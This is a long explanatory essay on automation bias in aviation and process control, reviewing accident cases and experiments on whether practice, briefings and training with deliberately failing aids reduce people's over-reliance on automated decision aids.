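On 28 February 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 from Stockholm and Oslo approached New York's Kennedy Airport in drizzle and fog. The crew was using an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, but the aircraft came in much too fast. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, it touched down about 4,700 feet along an 8,400-foot runway. The crew could not stop it in the remaining distance, so they steered right to avoid a pier carrying approach lights, and the aircraft ended up in a tidal waterway about 600 feet beyond the runway. All 177 people on board got out, a few with minor injuries.

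In its statement of probable cause, the Board found that the crew disregarded procedures for monitoring and controlling airspeed, continued the landing when they should have broken it off, and relied too much on an autothrottle with a history of recent malfunctions. Airspeed is one of the most prominent readings in a cockpit, so the information they needed was in front of them. As with the students who doubted their aid, the autothrottle's poor record did not ensure that the crew checked their airspeed.

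Crews sometimes do check and are still misled. Wood describes an approach to Addis Ababa on which the ground proximity warning sounded although a radio beacon and the position calculated by the flight management system both showed the aircraft on course. A second beacon disagreed with them, and an altitude call-out came when the crew did not expect it. The crew at first believed the two sources that matched. But the first beacon was wrong, and the flight management system had used it to calculate the position, so the two sources were not independent. The aircraft was between 4.5 and 7.7 nautical miles off track. Pilots can tell which readings are independent only if they know where each one comes from.

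Pilots can also miss an error when the wrong figures look familiar. On an Airbus A340-600, someone entered a take-off weight of 240 tonnes instead of 340. The computer returned take-off figures that would have been normal for the smaller A340-300, which the crew also flew. They read the figures back and cross-checked them carefully, but noticed nothing wrong. A relief pilot caught the error. Experience probably made it harder to see, because the crew had seen such figures many times.

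### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

Cases like these show that professional pilots sometimes rely on automation when they should not, and that people can be hurt as a result, but not how often this happens. Investigators study the flight that ran off the runway, but not the flights on which the crew monitored the airspeed just as poorly and the autothrottle worked, or those on which it failed and the crew noticed in time. Calculating a rate would require knowing how often automation fails in service and how often crews catch the failure.

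Collections of smaller incidents do not fill the gap. Wood searched the UK database of mandatory incident reports from 2002 and 2003 for words such as "autopilot" and "automation". The search produced 147 pages, which Wood had not yet classified, and missed relevant reports that an unrelated project later found. Most reports gave little detail. Pilots can also report only what they notice, so the database omits the most complete cases of over-reliance, in which an error goes unnoticed and does no harm.

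Accidents are also hard to classify. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Accident Analysis* lists the Kennedy overrun as a case in which investigators cited complacency and over-reliance on automatic systems. It also covers a fatal 1973 accident in which a Delta Air Lines DC-9 landed short in fog at Boston. According to its entry, the crew was preoccupied with questionable information from the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering. One analyst might count that as over-reliance, while another might conclude that the crew neglected everything else while trying to resolve a doubt about the display.

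A fall in accidents would not prove that training had worked, either. Suppose an automatic system fails once in 10,000 flights and crews miss 30% of its failures, or 30 per million flights. The manufacturer then improves the system so that it fails once in 100,000 flights, and crews, who now see it fail far less often, miss 60% of its failures, or six per million flights. Missed failures have dropped by 80%, although crews are twice as likely to miss each one. An airline that introduced a training course in the same years might wrongly credit the course for the drop.

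The small number of accidents makes the problem worse. If an airline group expects four over-reliance accidents in a decade and the underlying risk doesn't change, chance alone will produce two or fewer almost a quarter of the time. A fall to two after the group retrains its pilots would therefore not show that the training worked. The case for or against training has to rest on experiments, in which researchers decide when the aid fails and can compare trained people with untrained ones.

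### Is "complacency" only a label?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that the term "complacency" renames what happened without identifying a cause. An investigator might say that a crew missed the falling airspeed because they were complacent, then cite the missed airspeed as the evidence that they were complacent. No evidence could show such an explanation to be false.

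Hindsight makes it easy to judge that a crew watched the airspeed too little, because after an accident everyone knows which instrument mattered. The crew did not know this beforehand. They had dozens of readings to follow, and attention to one left less for the others.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They defended concepts such as trust in automation and situation awareness, arguing that researchers define them through measurements, distinguish them from one another and use them to make predictions that experiments can refute. The experiments on complacency support this argument. The prediction that constant reliability would make people miss more failures could have been wrong, and Thackray and Touchstone's prediction about their radar aid was wrong. Eye tracking also measures attention independently of whether the person then misses the failure.

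The reply answers Dekker's objection for laboratory studies, which have a comparison group, but much less well for accident reports. To show that the DC-10 crew at Kennedy monitored their airspeed unusually badly, an investigator would need to know how often other crews checked theirs on approaches that ended safely. If most crews checked about as rarely, "complacent" would describe normal practice at the airline, and retraining or blaming one crew would leave the risk unchanged. Observers on routine flights, like those who counted the missing altitude calls, can learn what normal practice is before anything goes wrong.

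## Practice, briefings and reminders to check

The simplest kind of training is more practice on the task. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that operators cannot overcome complacency with simple practice, based partly on an experiment by Indramani Singh, H. O. Sharma and Raja Parasuraman (2001), which Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008) describe in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*. Participants did the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks of the 1993 simulation entirely by hand, some for 30 minutes and others for 60. Automation then took over the gauges, and participants had to catch its failures. The extra half hour of practice did not reduce complacency. After either amount of practice, participants monitored the automation worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

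Practice by hand makes people better at reading gauges, but people in the 1993 experiment could already read them, since they caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do. They did badly at watching a gauge that a computer also monitored, and practice with the computer switched off doesn't train that skill.

### Practising with the automation on

Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, tested whether longer practice with the automation running helps people detect malfunctions it misses. Eighty non-pilots practised, half for 30 minutes and half for 60, and then did an hour of the simulation. The 60-minute group detected 50.8% of the malfunctions the automation missed and the 30-minute group 49.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

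An experiment can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it tested too few people. Here the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, from about 8 percentage points worse to 11 points better. The second half hour may therefore have helped a little, but it almost certainly did not lead people to detect most of the failures they were missing. The detection rate was 18 points higher among people whose automation varied in reliability than among those whose automation was constant.

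The longer practice did help people with the parts of the job they were attending to. They reacted faster to the failures they noticed and managed the fuel slightly better, though the fuel result was only borderline statistically significant.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a similar comparison with 120 people and three levels of reliability. Their abstract reports more complacency when reliability was high and constant, and does not mention any benefit from longer practice.

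These experiments compared a moderate amount of practice with twice as much. Because every group practiced, the experiments can't show what effect the first half hour had. The instructions in the 2007 experiment also discouraged good monitoring, because the experimenters told participants to attend only to the joystick and the fuel but still required them to catch whatever the automation missed.

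Another reason to expect little from this kind of practice is that it could teach people to be complacent. An hour with a mostly reliable aid is largely uneventful, and in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, uneventful use makes operators less careful.

Feedback could in principle fix that by alerting trainees to the failures they overlooked. In another experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, success or failure feedback on participants' performance made no difference to how many automation failures they detected. Those who received success feedback reported putting in less effort afterwards. But an overall verdict doesn't tell trainees which failures they missed, such as a gauge that drifted out of range while the green light stayed on.

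When people practise may matter more than how long. Singh and colleagues also recount an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy in which participants took the gauges back from the computer for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Once the automation resumed, they detected about 22% more of its failures than before. Half an hour of extra manual work before the automation started had made no measurable difference. The interruption therefore probably helped by breaking a habit that had already formed, which an airline can't do with a one-time course.

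### Practice in dividing attention

If complacency depends on where people direct their attention, a course could train attention directly. The best-known method is variable-priority training, which the psychologist Daniel Gopher and colleagues developed for people who have to do several things at once. Trainees practise all the tasks together while the instructor keeps changing how much each one counts. In one run the joystick might be worth three-quarters of the score and the gauges a quarter, and in the next run the reverse. Trainees with fixed priorities can stick to one way of dividing their attention, but changing priorities make them learn how much worse they do on each task when they neglect it, and how to shift attention on purpose.

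Variable-priority training seems well suited to the problem. The people in the 1993 experiment who faced constant automation appeared to decide early how closely they needed to watch it and then stick to that decision, and the training gives people practice in changing such decisions.

Metzger and colleagues (2000) tested this training in *Effects of Variable-Priority Training on Automation-Related Complacency*. The trained participants tended to be less complacent, but the difference was not large or consistent enough to rule out chance. Parasuraman and Manzey's review therefore reasonably treats the result as inconclusive. The result weakly supports the method and gives no evidence against it, so the experiment would have been worth repeating with more people.

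Even if the trend was real, the method teaches people to shift their attention but not to recognize when they should. In the laboratory, the instructor tells them when by announcing new priorities. An operator at work has to notice without prompting that the aid needs more watching, which Skitka's students seem not to have done.

### Telling students about the bias

Briefings are even cheaper, and most organisations would try them first. Skitka's final report to NASA describes the most informative test, a second experiment with the same simulated flying task and the same kind of fallible monitoring aid. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

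The experimenter told a third of the students that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, which was the usual wording in this research. Another third heard that they *must* check every directive. The last third heard that too, and were also told that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, that this leads to omission and commission errors, and that they could avoid these errors by checking every directive and watching the instruments even when the aid is silent. Everyone then practised for five minutes. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every directive.

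The explanation was the only measure with a statistically significant effect, and it affected only commission errors:

| What the experimenter told the students | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| They must check every directive, plus the explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

A talk lasting a few minutes cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. The students who heard it still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen.

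Students with an aid missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that tested for omission errors, and neither the briefings nor the prompt changed this significantly. In Skitka's earlier experiment, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events. The comparison is rough because the two experiments tested different people, but briefed students with an aid clearly missed far more events than students without one.

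A difference between the two errors could explain the pattern. When a wrong directive appears, the student has something to check, and the message can serve as a reminder of the briefing. An omission error happens when no directive appears, so the student has to remember to look at the gauges without a cue while following a moving target. The on-screen "Verify" could hardly have prevented omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid issued a directive. It also appeared with both right and wrong directives, and people soon stop reading a label that is always there.

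### How firm the numbers are

The statistics reported for the commission result are inconsistent. Skitka reports an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of the briefings. F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, and a value that high would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the averages and standard deviations printed beside it imply an F of only about 3.8, if each briefing group contained 32 crews (counting a student working alone as a crew of one). The numerator is about 12.6, so it may have been reported by mistake in place of the ratio.

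With an F of 3.8, differences this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. The explanation led to significantly fewer errors than the usual instructions, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.1 fewer out of six. Its advantage over the plain order to check is not significant, although Skitka reports that it is. Skitka also concluded that the order to check had no impact, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 more errors to 1.5 fewer.

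Skitka also tested four factors (the briefings, the prompt, crew size and trial order) against two kinds of error, which makes eight chances for a fluke. If no factor had any effect, at least one of the eight results would still look this strong about a fifth of the time. That is a reason to replicate the study, though even before it was run, the explanation was the measure most likely to work, and the averages fall in the expected order.

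The evidence that the explanation had no effect on omission errors is weak. If the explanation had cut them by a third, as it seems to have done with commission errors, a comparison between two briefings would detect this only about a quarter of the time, given groups of 32 and scores this spread out. It would miss even a halving about half the time.

Fewer commission errors might also reflect general suspicion of the aid. A student who ignored every directive would make no commission errors, but would also reject the aid's good advice. Skitka's results for this experiment cover only the two kinds of error, so they don't show whether the explanation taught students to tell good directives from bad ones or made them less willing to follow any of them.

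### A second pair of eyes

Cockpits have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses, and Skitka tested this idea with pairs of students. One student flew and pressed the buttons. The other, the co-pilot, had to help monitor the instruments while solving 75 multiplication problems that stood in for radio and navigation duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. This null result is more informative than the one on omission errors and briefings. If two people check independently and each misses about 31% of the unannounced events, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, which would reduce omission errors from 1.85 to about 0.6 out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment had a better than 90% chance of detecting a drop of that size, so the paired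 students were not checking independently.

One likely cause is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The multiplication problems probably mattered too, because that kind of task draws the co-pilot's attention away from an aid. Training two people to monitor is therefore not much use if each assumes the other is doing it.

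### The same measures with airline pilots

Students in a psychology experiment have little at stake, so the research group also tried the explanation and the on-screen prompt on professionals. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested 48 airline pilots in two-person crews in a NASA simulator. The crews made both kinds of error, and neither the explanation nor the prompt had a detectable effect. This experiment is weaker evidence about the value of a second person than the student experiment, because no pilots flew alone and the researchers could compare the crews only with single pilots from earlier work.

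It is poor evidence about training too, because the 48 pilots formed only 24 crews. Even in the most favourable design, with 12 crews trained and 12 untrained, a briefing that helped pilots as much as it had helped students avoid commission errors would produce a significant result only about four times in ten. Dividing the crews into more groups would make a significant result even less likely.

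Many of the pilots who acted on the false fire message seem to have believed they had checked it, which is a better reason to expect briefings to fail with pilots.

### Three versions of the result

Published summaries of these experiments conflict. The abstract of *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), the journal article on the student experiment, reports that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The abstract of a 1998 conference paper by the same research group reports that the training reduced omission errors in students. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review reports that the interventions had no effect.

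The journal abstract is almost certainly right. It agrees with the NASA report, which gives the average number of commission errors for each briefing and states that the rate of omission errors did not change. The conference abstract may reflect an early analysis or a mix-up of two similar terms. Anyone who relied on it would expect a briefing to help with silent failures, and there is no evidence that it does.

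The review describes the pilots' results accurately but not the students'. Explaining the bias to students reduced one kind of error but did not measurably reduce the other. It had no detectable effect on pilots, but that sample was too small to show a moderate effect. Someone who reads only the review would think that explaining the bias had failed in both experiments, and would miss the positive result from the much larger one, which had 96 student crews against 24 pilot crews.

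### From "did not" to "cannot"

Parasuraman and Manzey's claim about practice has better evidence than their claim about training and instructions. Several experiments found that longer practice did not reduce complacency, and the one with 80 participants was large enough to rule out a big benefit. The claim is about "simple practice", which is also a fair description of what the participants did.

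The evidence is much too narrow to support the claim that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In the student experiment, the training consisted of spoken instructions and then five minutes of practice. If a hospital gave its staff a short talk on hand-washing and infections did not fall, people would conclude that the talk was not enough, not that no training could reduce infections.

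Years of professional training don't provide the missing evidence, since the airline courses that Wood examined hardly mentioned over-reliance. To support the claim that training cannot eliminate automation bias, researchers would have to give people the strongest training anyone could devise, including practice with an aid that fails, test enough of them to detect a worthwhile improvement, and find that they still missed more problems than people without an aid. None of the experiments on practice, divided attention or briefings came close to meeting these conditions.

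The word "prevented" does make the claim easier to defend. If prevention means reaching the unaided standard, none of these measures prevented the bias or looked likely to. Even with the best of them, students followed more than two wrong directives in six. The review was right on the practical point that an organisation won't solve the problem with a slide about automation bias and a "please verify" label.

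The experiments may also make briefings look more effective than they are, because the students began the test within minutes of hearing the explanation, before its effect had time to wear off.

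## Training with an aid that fails

Before Skitka's experiment, some students were told about automation bias, but they did not see their aid fail in practice and then find out what they had missed. In exposure training, an instructor makes the aid fail on purpose while people are learning to use it and makes sure that they notice. The main experiments on this method come from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. They are the best evidence of what training can do, although Manzey also co-wrote the claim that training cannot prevent automation bias.

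### A simulation that records every check

The group used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to work out which of nine possible faults has occurred and send the matching repair order. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. The operator also has to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

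An aid called AFIRA raises the alarm and diagnoses the fault. The operator can check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so every check leaves a record.

For each fault, the researchers worked out which checks would confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults require two readings and harder ones three or four. The most complex require two readings and two interventions in the system to see how it reacts. The verification score is the share of these necessary checks that the operator completes before sending the repair order. An operator who opens three of four required readings scores 75%.

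Unlike a count of errors, this score shows how people treat the aid while it is right. It also distinguishes carelessness from efficiency. Over two hours with a reliable aid, participants in the 2012 paper's first experiment opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They kept completing about 93.5% of the necessary checks, close to what the justified-checking yardstick requires. A researcher who counted only clicks might have mistaken the decline for growing complacency. Participants skipped necessary checks mostly where checking was laborious, completing 97.6% of the checks for simple faults and 91.1% for the most complex.

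The score's weakness is that a click shows only that a reading was on the screen, not that the operator took it in.

In AutoCAMS, operators also get feedback on one kind of mistake, because the alarm stays red if they send the wrong repair order. In the Navy's gauge-monitoring task, by contrast, a missed malfunction simply disappeared.

### Wrong diagnoses during practice

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) warned all participants that the aid could fail, and also exposed some of them to wrong diagnoses during training. Because everyone heard the warning, any difference between the groups had to come from that exposure. The participants who had seen the aid fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but still not fully.

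When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. Five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five people were in the same group.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that people who had experienced wrong diagnoses did not take the same extra care with the alarm. While no alarm was on, they looked at the system no more often than the others did. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so the researchers designed another experiment to test it.

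### Missed alarms during practice

This time, the failures in training were missed alarms. Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers analysed data from 23. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. They had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so anyone who overlooked a missed alarm would find out.

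The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the next fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
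| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 2 of 11 people and 8 of 10. The groups were small, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. This is a big improvement over the briefing given to students, which had no detectable effect on their omission errors.

The people who had received only the warning caught up with the trained group after the aid had failed them once. The second fault the aid missed was probably not just easier to spot, because the trained group did equally well on both. This is the first-failure effect, in which people handle the first failure they experience with an aid worse than later ones. Exposure training seems to work largely by moving that first failure from the job to the classroom. The trained students were no better prepared for the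 next miss than people who had experienced a single failure at work, but a failure at work can kill people.

### Why one kind of failure does not teach another

The wrong diagnosis came at the end of the test, when everyone had just been through two missed alarms, and 17 of the 23 students still accepted it. The comparison between the groups is weak evidence on its own, because with so few people the experiment could have failed to detect that training raised or lowered commission errors by about 35 percentage points. But the high overall rate shows that recent experience of missed alarms did not protect people against a wrong diagnosis.

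Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this. The students were able to distrust one of the aid's functions without rejecting the others, just as a driver whose fuel gauge sticks has no reason to stop trusting the speedometer.

Course designers have to include every important kind of failure in the training. If a hospital trains radiologists only on scans where the software marks a bleed that isn't there, it should not expect them to search unmarked scans more carefully.

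A later experiment on a similar simulated process supports the same conclusion. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, or sometimes missed faults. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure. Those whose aid had missed faults during training relied very heavily on it when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Their training may have taught them that the aid could miss a fault but was always correct when it named one.

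If there is time to train for only one kind of failure, wrong advice may be the better choice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a perfect decision aid, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. But people can see when advice is missing and start working on the problem themselves. An alarm that fails to sound gives them no such cue, so the result does not show that missed alarms are less dangerous than wrong advice.

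### Can training prepare people for failures they have not met?

No course can cover every way a complicated aid might fail. An alternative is to teach people to diagnose unfamiliar failures. *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (van Leeuwen, 2020) tested this approach on 20 private pilots in a full-motion flight simulator. All practised with the same autopilot failures, but ten knew about each failure beforehand, while the other ten did not and had to work out the problem themselves.

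In the test, the pilots who had trained without foreknowledge responded somewhat faster to new failures, while those who had trained with it handled repeated failures somewhat better. Van Leeuwen had predicted the direction of both differences. Both were of medium size, but neither was statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, a true difference of that size would produce a significant result less than a fifth of the time.

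The experiment is therefore worth repeating with more pilots. Even then, its results would be of limited use, because both groups practised with failures and the pilots mostly noticed the problem but did not understand it. With automation bias, the operator often does not notice that anything is wrong.

van Paassen (2024), who sat on the thesis committee, argues with colleagues that training programmes with simulated automation and equipment failures will still be needed when AI-supported automation enters the workplace.

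### What people do without the aid

The experiments on missed alarms and wrong diagnoses compared trained people with people who had only heard a warning. Finding out whether any bias remains after training also requires a comparison group working without an aid. The first experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues included such a group.

Fifty-six engineering students took part. Fourteen diagnosed every fault themselves, and the other 42 used one of three versions of the aid. One version only named the fault, another also listed what to do, and the most automated carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis.

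The aid was right 18 times in a row over about two hours. Then it gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. This rate did not differ significantly among the three versions of the aid, so leaving more of the repair to students did not protect them from the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

This comparison partly supplies the baseline for commission errors that Skitka's experiment lacked, because people without an aid can get the same case wrong too. One of the 14 students without an aid (7%) did, so the error rate was about 36 percentage points higher among students with one. Before that failure, the aid had clearly helped. Students using it diagnosed practically all faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone.

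### The second wrong diagnosis

The paper's other experiment tested how good and bad experiences with the aid affect people's response to its next failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported the same data in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*, so the two publications count as one experiment.

Eighty-eight engineering students used the most automated version of the aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis in the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong diagnosis that served as the test.

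| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The aid had not failed before | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| The aid had failed once, at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail. The researchers calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than three times in 100. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about five in 100. The result is suggestive and agrees with the finding on missed alarms, where a single failure also made people much better at catching the next one of the same kind.

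The length of use made no significant difference. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row made slightly fewer errors than those who had seen five, although they should have made more if uneventful use makes people steadily more careless. Two hours may be too short for people to become careless, but in the gauge-monitoring experiments they became complacent within about 20 minutes. Those gauges needed watching all the time, whereas in AutoCAMS an alarm alerts the operator when there is something to check.

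After the early failure, the students' ratings of trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over the two hours, they completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure, and they took no measurably longer over each diagnosis. Trainers therefore don't have to keep people suspicious of an aid to keep them checking it. This also fits Skitka's finding that people's beliefs about an aid don't determine how closely they check it.

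### Did exposure eliminate the bias?

After the aid had given them one wrong diagnosis, 4.5% of students followed the next wrong one. In the first experiment, 7% of students working without the aid got the fault wrong. Students who had seen the aid fail therefore appeared to do at least as well as those without it, a result that practice, briefings and reminders had not come close to achieving.

This comparison is fragile. One error among 14 unaided students is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about a third. The two experiments also used different people. Students in the second had to pass a 45-minute skill test before taking part, which may be why even those who had never seen the aid fail made errors only 20% of the time, compared with 43% in the first. A proper comparison would have included an unaided group in the same experiment.

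The conditions were also favourable. The students met the same kind of failure they had experienced at most about two hours earlier, and all the necessary evidence was a few clicks away. The early failure happened in the same session as the test, so they didn't have to transfer the lesson from a training room to a workplace.

Still, it weakens the strong reading of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that no training could bring the error rate of people with an aid down to that of people without one. For one kind of failure, a single experience may have been enough to do this over a short time. But errors did not fall to zero. Two students followed the wrong diagnosis even though the aid had failed them before, and two of the 11 students trained on missed alarms overlooked the first fault that the aid missed.

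### Three routes to a commission error

In the first 2012 experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Instructors usually tell people who have followed bad advice to check next time, which would have been useless to those 11.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. They seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in, another case of inattentional blindness. However, some of them may have noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it.

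To separate these explanations, the researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

| Route to the error | Opened all the necessary readings | Correctly reported what they showed | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
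| Not checking fully | No | – | 6 |
| Looking without taking it in | Yes | No | 4 |
| Seeing the contradiction and discounting it | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Of the four students who looked at the contradictory information without taking it in, three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much lower, but the aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

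The questions tested memory, so a student might have read the low flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis anyway and then remembered the flow that the diagnosis implied. Something similar may have happened to the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had not been there. The questions came within moments of the decision, which makes such a memory error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

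### Which routes exposure training closes

The evidence that this training helps is strongest for students who do not check fully. In both experiments that tested it, experiencing a wrong diagnosis from the aid made people complete more of the necessary checks. Experiencing missed alarms made people look at the system more often when no alarm was on.

Exposure may also help people take in what they look at. The researchers do not report how many errors of each type came from students who had already seen the aid fail. But those students made only two errors, so at least three of the five errors that followed a full check must have come from the others. The rise in checking, from 92.0% to 97.4%, also seems small beside the fall in errors from nine to two. A plausible guess, though one based on very few errors, is that people who have seen the aid fail read a gauge to find out whether the diagnosis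 is right, while people who have not read it only to complete the procedure.

Discounting is too rare in these data to judge how training affects it. In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first opened everything they needed to disprove it, but nobody asked them what they had seen, so they may have been inattentive rather than discounting the evidence. Training against discounting would probably have to teach people how to decide which source to believe when two disagree, which exposure alone does not. The AutoCAMS students had an easy version of this problem because the readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. It was much harder for the crew approaching Addis Ababa, because two of their sources agreed and both were wrong.

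An instructor should also debrief students differently for each of these routes. A student who skipped a reading needs to see the record of clicks, but that record would reassure a student who opened every reading. The instructor should instead ask that student what the nitrogen flow was before showing the true figure.

### Who still makes the error

Most people resist a wrong diagnosis even the first time, so it would be useful to know in advance who won't. In the missed-alarm experiment, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who caught it. While the aid was still working, an instructor could have used students' records to identify many of those who would follow the wrong diagnosis.

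In the first 2012 experiment, records of students' checks would not have identified those who went on to follow the wrong diagnosis, because until the aid failed they had checked about as much as the others and spent as long on each reading. Where people have learned to perform a complete check, giving them a wrong diagnosis may be the only way to find out who is paying attention.

Carelessness also depends on circumstances. In another AutoCAMS experiment, 16 students received the aid's first wrong diagnosis during the day, and 16 received it in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. Seven of the rested students followed it, compared with one of the tired students. The tired students completed more of the necessary checks, probably because they knew they were more likely to make mistakes, but they had to put in more effort and responded more slowly on a secondary task. The result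 shows that people who have never seen an aid fail can check it well if they have some other reason to be careful.

### How long the benefit lasts

The early wrong diagnosis in the 2012 paper still affected checking two hours later, after 20 correct diagnoses, and the effect showed no sign of declining. Both repeat errors came from the students who had waited longest for the next failure. This is consistent with a fading benefit, but a difference of two errors to none could easily be chance.

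Twenty correct diagnoses is not many, since the radiologists in the invented hospital would see that many of the software's results in less than a day.

In the experiment with a one-week gap, differences in trust between people who had trained with reliable and unreliable aids disappeared during the test. The training may still have had an effect, since in the 2012 experiment people kept checking at a high rate while their trust recovered. People who had trained with missed faults relied heavily on wrong diagnoses, which suggests, if anything, that training on one kind of failure still leaves people unprepared for another a week later.

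A week is still short when people take months or years to get used to an aid at work. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have to compress this process into a few hours and that it is hard to say how this affects the results. To measure how fast the benefit fades, researchers would have to train people on several kinds of failure, send them back to a reliable aid, and test different groups after a week, three months and a year. Each person could be tested only once, because experiencing the failure in the test would train them again.

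If one noticed failure restores good checking, an organisation can maintain the benefit by making sure that operators keep encountering failures they can learn from, without needing a course whose effects last for years. Operators could encounter these failures in regular simulator sessions, which airline pilots already have, or through known errors planted in live work. The right interval between failures is unknown, and it may differ depending on whether the aid misses an alarm or gives a wrong diagnosis.

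## Why some over-reliance is left after training

A few students were misled by an aid's failure even after they had experienced an earlier one. A better course might have helped them, but some errors would probably remain after any course. The simplest reason is that checking takes time, and an operator who only partly checks a very reliable aid may be making good use of the time saved.

### When a check costs more than it saves

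Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, and Moray again in 2003, that an operator who divided attention perfectly would still miss some failures. An operator with several instruments can't watch them all at once, and the best division of attention gives little to an instrument that almost never goes wrong. Moray and Inagaki therefore objected to calling such operators complacent, which is, in words that Aerossurance quotes, "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

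The justified-checking yardstick rests on the same reasoning. In symbols, its rule is to check when

p × d × L > c,

with p for the chance that the aid is wrong, d for the chance that a check reveals it, L for the loss avoided and c for the cost of the check. Take L = 100, c = 0.5 and d = 0.9. Then p has to exceed 0.5 ÷ 90, so checking pays only if the aid errs more than about once in 180 cases.

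If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, checking every case would cost 500 and save 90 on average. A perfectly trained operator who has no way to tell which case is wrong would therefore check none and miss the error.

But training can move the break-even point. If practice makes a check five times quicker, c falls to 0.1, and checking is worthwhile for any aid that errs more than once in 900 cases. At the original checking speed, an operator who often looks at readings without taking them in might have a d of only 0.3, and checking would then be worthwhile only if the aid erred more than once in 60 cases. Teaching people to read attentively therefore gives them more reason to check, and so does teaching them where p is high, as with the invented hospital's patients on blood thinners.

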